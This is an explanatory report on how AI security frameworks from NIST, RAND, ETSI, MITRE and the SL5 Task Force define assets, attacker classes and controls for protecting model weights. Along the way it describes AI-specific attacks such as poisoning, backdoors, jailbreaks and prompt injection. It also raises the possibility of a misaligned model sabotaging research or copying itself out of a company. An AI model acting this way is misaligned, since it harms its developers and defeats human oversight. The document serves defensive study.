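# How AI Security Frameworks Specify Threats, Mechanisms and Operational Controls

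## Controls, catalogues and the parts of an AI security framework

An AI security framework is a document that sets out what an organisation should protect in its AI systems, from whom, and how. Governments, standards bodies, research institutes and industry groups publish them. Some consist of a dozen or so broad principles, while others contain hundreds of separate measures, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Much of the material comes from security guidance for ordinary computers that predates the AI systems it now covers, and specialists disagree about how much of it still applies.

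### Basic terms

A family keeps a bicycle in a garden shed. The bicycle is the asset, the thing the family wants to protect. The threat is a thief who tries shed doors at night. The shed's bolt slides back from the outside, which is a vulnerability, a weakness the thief can use. The family buys a padlock, which is a control, a measure that reduces the risk. A household rule that the last person out of the shed brings the key indoors is also a control.

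A thief with bolt cutters can still take the bicycle. That remaining chance of theft is the residual risk, and the family has to decide what to do about it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the US non-profit MITRE to securing AI systems, lists an organisation's options for residual risk: accept it, transfer it, ignore it, or manage it by other means such as insurance or contingency planning.

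A mechanism is how an attack succeeds or how a control stops it. The thief's mechanism is sliding the bolt by hand. The padlock works because it keeps the bolt from sliding, and it stops working if somebody hides the key where the thief can find it.

AI security frameworks also use terms specific to AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, defines a model as a mathematical construct that produces a prediction or other output from input data. Developers make a model by training, in which an algorithm works through training data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the theft leaves the owner's copy in place. Inference is the use of the trained model on new input, such as a prompt, the text with which a user asks for something.

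Attackers can interfere at either stage. In data poisoning, they plant harmful examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. In prompt injection, they place instructions in the model's input, perhaps on a web page it will read, and the model follows these instead of the user's. ETSI cites both among the reasons AI needs security requirements beyond those for traditional software.

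An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, gives the fullest official definition. It defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own towards a specified goal. An agent usually has at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. Larger agent systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

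### Why catalogues exist

A government with thousands of computer systems cannot sensibly ask every office to work out its own security controls from scratch, if only because nobody could then compare one office's security with another's. US law requires federal agencies to implement minimum controls, which come from Special Publication 800-53, the control catalogue NIST first published in 2005.

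The current revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is 492 pages long and contains 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk. It is mandatory for federal systems, except national security systems, which have their own rules, and optional for everyone else. It draws on requirements from defence, finance, health care, energy and manufacturing, among other fields, which helps explain why organisations outside government have chosen to use it. A shared catalogue also gives them a common vocabulary and lets one agency accept another's evidence that a system is secure.

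NIST presented the 2020 revision as suitable for organisations of any sector and size, and for systems from supercomputers to internet-connected household devices. Because its controls have to fit all of these, they must leave a great deal unspecified.

### One control taken apart

For example, the control AC-6, least privilege, limits each person and program to the access the job needs. "AC" stands for the access control family, and the 6 is the control's place in the list, not its rank.

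NIST tells organisations to limit users, and any "processes acting on behalf of users", to the authorised access they need for their assigned tasks. The quoted phrase matters for AI because an agent is such a process.

The next part is a discussion, which organisations can use as needed. For AC-6, NIST advises them to run system processes at no higher privilege than the work requires, to consider creating extra roles and accounts where these help, and to apply least privilege during development as well as operation. The control then lists twelve related controls. Least privilege has little effect without some of these, such as AC-3, which covers the enforcement of access decisions.

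AC-6 also has ten enhancements, optional additions that make the base control stronger or more specific. An organisation that picks an enhancement must also implement the base control. Most of these enhancements contain parameters, the blanks in a control's text. Some parameters in the catalogue accept any value, while others have a fixed list of options. Once an organisation fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the system against the completed text.

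A baseline is a preselected set of controls for systems of a given importance. Under the scheme in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), an agency rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (someone alters data or systems) and availability (the system is not there when people need it). The worst of these ratings makes the system low-, moderate- or high-impact, and each level has its baseline. AC-6 itself belongs to the moderate and high baselines but not to the low one. Its enhancements are scattered:

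| Enhancement | What it requires | Blanks to fill | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6(1) | Authorise access to security functions and information | People or roles; functions; information | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(2) | Use ordinary accounts for work unrelated to security | Security functions or information | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(3) | Allow privileged commands over a network only for compelling needs | Commands; needs | High |
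| AC-6(4) | Provide separate processing domains | None | None |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts | People or roles | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(6) | Bar outsiders from privileged access | None | None |
| AC-6(7) | Review privileges and remove those no longer necessary | Frequency; roles or classes of users | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(8) | Stop software from running at higher privilege than its user | Software | None |
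| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | None | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(10) | Stop ordinary users from executing privileged functions | None | Moderate, high |

Much of what a control requires in practice depends on how its blanks are filled. As printed, AC-6(7) could be satisfied by a yearly review of administrators' accounts or a weekly review of everyone's. Sometimes a central body fills the blanks for everyone under it. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the rules under which US agencies buy cloud services, fills the blank in AC-6(2) with "all security functions", which leaves a cloud provider little room to interpret the control narrowly.

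Baselines are starting points too. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control* (2025) adds AC-6(6) and AC-6(8), which are not in any baseline. Removing a control is harder than adding one because NIST expects a written reason and an official's approval.

### What a framework can state or leave out

AC-6 contains much more about what to do than about why. The same comparison works for any framework, because its writers can include or omit each of seven parts. The first three are the assets, the attackers (including their abilities and knowledge), and the attacks considered. The fourth is a written rationale for each control, which explains why it answers a given threat and what must hold for it to work. A padlock, for example, works only if intruders can't get the key. The last three are the text of the control itself, a test of whether it works, and a procedure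 for revising the framework when attacks or technology change.

NIST spreads these parts over several publications and barely covers some of them. AC-6 concerns access in general and doesn't specify an asset. NIST mentions attackers in the discussion of AC-6(9), where it explains that logs help detect misuse by insiders and by advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who stay in a system for a long time. This passage is also the closest the control comes to a full rationale. The control names no attacks, but an outside mapping, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, pairs it with entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's public list of hacking techniques. One entry is credential dumping, in which an intruder extracts passwords and other login secrets from a computer's operating system. The procedures for testing AC-6 are in a companion volume, SP 800-53A.

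Other publishers divide their material differently. ETSI puts its 13 principles in one document and its guidance on checking conformity in another. Kressel and colleagues cover threats, the controls that address them, the residual risk, and interview questions for assessors in a single document.

A catalogue may have good reason to leave a part out. One that covers every kind of system, for example, cannot specify one attacker that applies to all of them. But if the framework built on the catalogue does not supply the missing part, security staff who may know little about AI have to do it.

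### What carries over to AI

Anyone who writes or chooses an AI security framework therefore needs to decide which of the seven parts they can take from a general catalogue and which they must write for AI.

AI security frameworks have a good case for reusing many existing security controls. AI models run on ordinary computers behind ordinary logins, and a thief may need only an administrator's password to steal the weights. NIST makes this argument for its own AI project, saying that the security of AI systems is closely intertwined with that of the underlying infrastructure and that existing controls provide a common technical foundation. Kressel and colleagues reuse the NIST catalogue partly so that assessment teams can keep using a process they already know.

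Kressel and colleagues also warn that AI systems are often non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, and that assessors who formed their criteria on traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI. In one example, which has no close match in older software, a model changes after exposure to sensitive information. Its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model and that a clever prompt might extract it, so the owner has to protect the whole model as sensitive data. This is consistent with the text of AC-6, but the text wouldn't prompt an assessor to think of it.

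The least privilege requirement applies to an agent word for word, but the judgement it calls for is harder to carry over. A payroll program has a fixed job, so an administrator can list the files it needs. An agent chooses among many possible actions in pursuit of a goal that someone may have typed a minute ago, so it is hard to know in advance what access is "necessary" for its task. The control enhancement AC-6(8) raises another difficulty. NIST warns there that software running at higher privilege than its users may indirectly give those users more power than anyone assigned to them. The warning fits an office assistant with access to everyone's files, yet no baseline includes the enhancement.

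The baselines also do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats, and NIST advises organisations that face either to expect to need further controls. A company guarding valuable weights has reason to worry about both. The machines in AI data centres may also differ from what the catalogue's users are used to. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these centres with older supercomputing facilities to look for security gaps.

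The control text of AC-6 is easy to reuse, but filling in its blanks, choosing enhancements and justifying those decisions require people who understand the AI system. The division between reusable text and system-specific work may differ for other controls, and some attacks on AI may have no existing control that fits.

### The documents and their status

NIST's own answer is a set of overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. For this project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST has published a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline for one of five planned uses (January 2026), but no complete draft of any overlay. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST renamed the project in October but left its earlier publications unchanged.

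The catalogue dates from 2020, but NIST issued an update, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure (NIST, 2025). The 2025 changes did not alter the baselines. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated in July 2026, lists no later release.

RAND, a US research institute, and the SL5 Task Force concentrate on protecting model weights from very capable attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a control catalogue for AI in the cloud, and MITRE's ATLAS is a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems. The international body ISO, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and China's standards bodies write formal standards. European standards are voluntary but can gain legal weight when the European Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica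 la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission did this in October 2026 for a standard on quality management in high-risk AI.

The NIST, ETSI and MITRE documents stood as follows in December 2026:

| Issuer or authors | Document | Date | Status | Intended user | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | SP 800-53, control catalogue | September 2020 | Final; Release 5.2.0 (August 2025) | Any organisation | Binding for US federal systems, otherwise voluntary |
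| NIST | SP 800-53B, baselines | October 2020 | Final | Mainly US federal agencies | Binding for US federal systems, otherwise voluntary |
| NIST | Control overlays for AI | Concept paper, August 2025 | In development | Organisations that use or develop AI | Voluntary |
| Guo and Tomlinson (NIST) | SP 800-239, AI data centres | July 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed in September | Builders and operators of AI data centres | Not binding |
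| NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices for incidents | October 2026 | Version 1.0 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline requirements | December 2025 | Adopted; deadline for national adoption was 30 September 2026 | Organisations in the AI supply chain | Voluntary |
| Kressel and colleagues (MITRE) | SAFE-AI | April 2025 | Published report, not a government position | Security and AI professionals, including assessors | Voluntary |

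## Stating what is protected and from whom

A company needs to decide what it is protecting, and from whom, before it can sensibly choose among the hundreds of controls in a catalogue such as SP 800-53. A locked server room will stop a curious teenager, but a foreign intelligence service may be able to recruit the person who holds the key.

Several AI frameworks take their attacker classes from the same RAND report. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines a matching security level for each. AI developers now refer to these levels by number in their safety policies, and the non-profit SL5 Task Force is named after the highest.

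### How the choice of asset changes the controls

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft or imitation of the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time). It focuses on weights partly because using stolen ones costs so little. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The report estimates that this computing costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

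Weights are easier to guard than many of a company's other secrets because they are so large. Frontier models take up terabytes. If a device let only one gigabyte a day leave the server, a thief would need nearly three years to steal a one-terabyte model. The same device would do little to protect the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers this second kind of asset, the techniques and know-how that make models better. It keeps RAND's five attacker classes and lists 44 ways to steal such insights. Six are additions specific to insights, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or drawing her into conversation. The paper's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and machines hold the complete idea. It suggests that a company might reasonably keep its weights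 at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

The choice of which harm to prevent matters as much. Nevo and colleagues leave out data poisoning, and also prompt injection unless it makes a computer run an attacker's code, because neither is likely to help anyone steal weights. This is sensible for their purpose, but if a company adopted the RAND levels as its whole security programme, nothing in the list of attacks would lead it to check its training data for poisoning.

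### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues call their classes operational capacities and number them OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
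| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
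| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in more than one class. A skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, and as OC3 when it spends months on a single target. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations count as OC5. A company that worries about a state therefore has to estimate how badly that state wants its model.

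The budgets cover only the operation. An agency that already has access to a telephone network does not have to buy it again, so a state can do much more with $10 million than a criminal group can. For the same reason, Nevo and colleagues distrust rating a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency may already have one from an earlier operation.

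Insiders are hard to place on a single scale. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking skill but can open files that a criminal group would spend months trying to reach. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap, so protection from the whole class requires both sets.

### From attack vectors to security levels

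An attack vector is a way to get closer to the asset, such as bribing an employee. Nevo and colleagues found 38 vectors for stealing weights. They generally required evidence that somebody had used a vector successfully in the real world, but they made exceptions for a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and for a few that several experts vouched for although there was no public evidence.

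They then asked experts how feasible each vector was for each class. The 32 people they interviewed included government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of carrying out the attack, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table gives one example from each of the nine categories.

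| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker has not yet found or fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as tricking staff out of a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Backdoors that someone deliberately built into a product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
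| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction, working out the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | Getting past locks and guards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
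| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These scores rate how likely a single operation is to bring the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so they are not the chance of losing the weights. The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic defences, so a well-defended company should do better. But repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one operation has a 30 per cent chance, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

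A vector counts as feasible for a class if it scores above 1. Of the 38 vectors, 10 are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase comes at OC3, which covers organised criminals and insiders. States add fewer new vectors, but they are much more likely to succeed with those already feasible for OC3. Only two vectors score 5 for OC3, while 20 do for OC5. The only vector feasible for OC5 alone is a military takeover of the site.

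Nevo and colleagues used these scores to decide where each control belongs. A defence against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers can feasibly use that vector. For example, getting an agent hired at the company scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so under this rule defences against it start at level 4. They then adjusted the lists of controls in consultation with experts, partly to add layers of defence in case one fails, so the scores explain much of each list but not all of it.

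The resulting levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to OC1 to OC5, and each includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND says that an SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts", but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states. When it published the report, RAND considered SL5 unachievable and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

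### One model server, two attackers

Suppose a company keeps a model on one server and sells access to it over the internet. The company first prepares for an OC3 criminal group with ten professionals, several months and $1 million. The group's best options include tricking an administrator into revealing a password, bribing an employee and getting in through a supplier.

At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND has the company assume that an attacker will steal a password or bribe an employee. To keep either from being enough to steal the weights, authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also looks for unusual activity, runs an insider threat programme and pays an elite outside team to attack it.

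The company now learns that a state wants the model. Most of the SL3 defences still help, but many of them are software, and a state may have zero-days that let it take over the server's operating system and tamper with the program meant to prevent copying. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends against trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the points where security depends on them. A physical device limits how fast data can leave. Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data protected even from the machine's own operating system, protects the weights while the model runs.

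| Part of the defence | Criminal group (SL3) | State, standard operation (SL4) | State, top priority (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Software interface that makes copying difficult | Hardware limit on output rate | Completely isolated network |
| The room | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, no personal devices nearby, some protection against eavesdropping on emissions | Supervision for everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |
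| Staff | Insider threat programme | Advanced programme, occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Security as good as the company's own | Code audits for hardware, a strict list of permitted software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

The company needs some controls against every attacker, including least privilege, which RAND already lists at SL1. The number of people with access should still shrink, but the experts disagreed about how far. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

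The last column, SL5, would require the company to reconsider the service itself. The company sells access over the internet, and RAND did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models under such conditions, with devices that let data pass in only one direction. The paper considers proven technology sufficient to build one today. However, the software is fixed and connections are limited, so the paper recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

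### The SL5 Task Force's threat model

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published by the Task Force in March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues start from the same top attacker, a state-backed operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They focus mainly on a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect states to have strong reasons to steal a system that could do this, or to stop a rival from having it.

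The second motive requires a longer list of assets than RAND's, since an attacker who wants to stop a rival can damage a model without stealing it. The Task Force protects four:

- Frontier models that pass a capability threshold set by the company.
- Research and software that would help somebody build a comparable model.
- Inputs, because an attacker could use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor.
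- Outputs, because a rival could train its own model on them or use them to work out how the original functions.

The company has to protect the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their confidentiality. It therefore needs controls that RAND had no reason to include, such as screening all outside data for malicious content before it enters the protected network. The Task Force bases its physical security rules on US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the company is guarding only against the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research.

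Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible attackers. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They treat this as a distinct form of insider threat. They include no controls specifically for it but expect later revisions to address it more directly. They argue that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against such models.

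That is convincing for escape, because a limit on outgoing data obstructs a model that tries to copy itself just as it obstructs a spy. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a model that writes a company's research code has legitimate access to that code. The draft's interviews and reference checks for human staff also have no obvious equivalent for a model. Until a later revision fills this gap, a company that relies heavily on AI models for research will need to find controls for them elsewhere.

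The draft also names an attacker that its own controls may not stop. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and it describes the best available methods for detecting malicious data as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A vaguer threat model would have hidden both problems and given companies less reason to start work on them now.

### Attackers in developers' policies and the EU Code

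Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, varies the attacker with what the model can do. For each capability threshold it contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own, and a separate plan for the company. The industry recommendations are as follows:

| What the model can do | Who the developer must guard against | Security the policy expects |
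|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage while people rely on it heavily | The AI system itself | Likely some mix of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour |
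| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI | Any group, even one backed by a leading state, and insiders with the highest access | Roughly RAND SL4, plus strong internal controls |

For the second row, Anthropic's plan for itself is less demanding than the industry recommendation of SL4, which involves states. The company promises protections at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. When it introduced these in May 2025, the security measures were meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. That month Anthropic also amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard covers. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

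The last row of the table also differs from the Task Force's draft. Both concern AI that can automate AI research, but Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 and the Task Force recommends SL5. RAND defines SL4 as protection against a state's standard operations, and a state would probably give such a model higher priority than that. Anthropic partly addresses this by basing its recommendation on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. If the leading states joined such a regime, developers would only need to plan for weaker attackers. Without such an agreement, SL4 looks too low. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers.

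Other developers have cited lower levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that sets security for misuse risks "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". A company that adopts a RAND level also adopts its exclusions, which a reader would not know from the label alone. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while warning that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

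The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI approaches security through risk. It is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly risk that could affect society on a large scale. Signatories commit to a framework for keeping those risks acceptable, according to the Code's text on the website *AI Act Documents*. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk.

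The terms "acceptable" and "state of the art" do not specify which controls a server needs. State-of-the-art measures for stopping criminals differ from those for stopping an intelligence agency, and cost far less. A provider still has to connect the risk to particular attackers before its security staff can act on it. One way is to identify who could cause a catastrophe with the model if they stole it, as Anthropic does in its table.

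### Whether anyone can measure an attacker level

Critics of these schemes can object that nobody can reliably show that a system has reached a given level. The 2025 review of safety policies makes a narrow version of this objection. RAND quantifies its attackers' resources, such as $10,000 and several weeks for OC2, but says only that a system at a given security level can "likely" stop them. Without a probability, two assessors could disagree about whether the same system passes.

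Adding a probability would not help much at the top of the scale, where a company cannot realistically test its defenses. It can pay a good security tester to spend several weeks and $10,000 on an attack, which is close to an OC2 operation, and it can spend more to imitate OC3. But it cannot hire 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public and give them $1 billion and decades of prior access. Evidence from real attacks is also thin. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted believed that the vast majority of such state operations never become public.

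That leaves expert judgement, which is least consistent at the highest security levels, where it matters most. RAND's experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An auditor who certified a company at SL5 would have to decide which of these experts to believe.

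Attackers' capabilities also change. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful. Ten criminals with $1 million are still OC3 under RAND's definition, but with good AI tools they may succeed at attacks that experts in 2024 thought beyond them. RAND warned that its scores reflected the time of writing and marked several kinds of attack, including all the AI-specific ones, as liable to change very quickly. A framework that cites the 2024 levels without rechecking the scores will probably underestimate weaker attackers first.

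One response is to tie the classes to real events. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) does this for budgets, with five tiers based on what past attacks cost. The lowest tier includes the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament, at $75, and the highest includes the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, at about $69 million in today's prices. These examples make it easier to check where a tier begins. But the top tier covers everything above $10 million, so it groups a religious cult with states that have intelligence services. The taxonomy rightly treats infrastructure separately, because a framework that measured attackers by budget alone would miss most of the difference between OC3 and OC4.

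RAND concedes that its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and controversial. A separate RAND study of how other high-risk industries enforce security found that a working regime needs four things: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The five levels help with the requirements but do not supply the other three.

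For certification, the objection is largely right, at least above SL3, but that does not mean frameworks should stop naming attackers. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation decide what it needs, and that organisations can then reach wildly different conclusions about what protection against the same attacker requires. This is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but harder to accept when a theft would harm the public.

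An attacker class narrows those differences even if nobody can measure it precisely. A company that plans for OC3 has to deal with bribery, and one that plans for OC4 also has to consider that a new employee may be working for a foreign government. An assessor can check whether the company has a control for each threat without knowing exactly how likely it is to work. Outsiders can also see when a company changes its commitments. Anthropic's 2025 amendment concerned a single footnote, but because the policy named the insiders it excluded, anyone could compare the two versions and see that the company had narrowed its promise.

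## Listing the attacks specific to AI

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, only five of which are specific to AI. The other 33, such as bribery and stolen passwords, threaten any company with valuable secrets, and experienced security staff will think of most of them unprompted. They are less likely to think of stickers that make a car's camera misread a road sign, or of secret edits to a training set.

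Security teams can look up attacks specific to AI in published lists, which frameworks can also cite. NIST has a taxonomy of these attacks, and MITRE maintains ATLAS, a larger collection that it updates often. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, publishes top-ten lists for language models and for agents.

### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data. In this report, which NIST numbers AI 100-2 E2025, they leave attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity lists. A thief who copies the weights with a stolen password is therefore outside their taxonomy, while one who reconstructs a model by sending it thousands of questions is inside it. They sort attacks by five properties:

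| Property | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts; generative AI, which produces text, images or other content |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training; deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise; for generative AI, also misuse |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of training data, the model, its source code, its inputs or the outside documents it reads; the ability to send it queries |
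| Attacker's knowledge | White-box (full knowledge of the system), gray-box (partial), black-box (little or none) |

The capabilities are the most useful part for a defender because they show what access an attack requires. Membership inference, described below, can require only the ability to send queries, so any company that sells access to a model has to consider it. Poisoning usually requires control of some training data.

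An attacker can sometimes compromise a model by poisoning its training data without controlling the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning. For example, a company that trains a malware detector may get its examples from a public platform and its labels ("malicious" or "harmless") from antivirus software. An attacker can upload files to the platform but can't choose their labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker controls the labels.

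### Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse

In an evasion attack, somebody alters an input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong answer. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on road signs, and with printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer pass as someone else. Fraudsters have used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people in masks. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service.

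Poisoning takes place during training. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, which the owner can usually see in its accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs and barely affects those figures, so it is much harder to notice. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Attackers can also tamper with the model itself, for example by offering other developers a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning, in which the new owner trains the model further, and safety training.

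A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which reveals their diagnosis if the set contains only patients with a rare disease. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it trained on, so the attacker can measure its error on the record and guess that the record was in the set if the error is below a threshold, such as the average for training examples. Vassilev and colleagues also count model extraction as a privacy attack, although the secrets it exposes belong to a company. They cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, so the attacker can only build a model that performs about as well.

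In a misuse attack, which applies to generative AI, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model, perhaps to obtain instructions for something dangerous. A jailbreak does this with a cleverly written prompt, while someone who can modify the weights may be able to train the model to stop refusing. According to a theoretical result in the NIST report, if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model vulnerable.

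### How the identifiers work

Each attack has an identifier, so that a customer and a supplier can be sure they mean the same one. For example, NISTAML.031 is model extraction. The digits 03 stand for privacy compromises, and the final 1 identifies the attack within that category. The other categories are 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain attacks. Category 05 is defined by the attacker's route, while the others are defined by the attacker's goal.

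The digits in an identifier are only a rough guide to the attacker's goal. Data poisoning is NISTAML.013, which looks like an availability attack, but the index also lists it under integrity for generative AI. Direct prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under all four goals. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one for attacks that harm availability, one for attacks that harm integrity and one for attacks that arrive through a supplier.

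The index also omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which appear in the body of the report and cover ways to disrupt a model with instructions hidden in documents. A company that copied only the index into its risk software would miss them. NIST has acknowledged an unspecified error on the page where the index begins and says on the report's publication page that it will address the error in a future update. Vassilev and colleagues write that NIST intends to update the report as new attacks and defences emerge, but the publication page lists no successor to the March 2025 edition.

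### Attackers who know the defence

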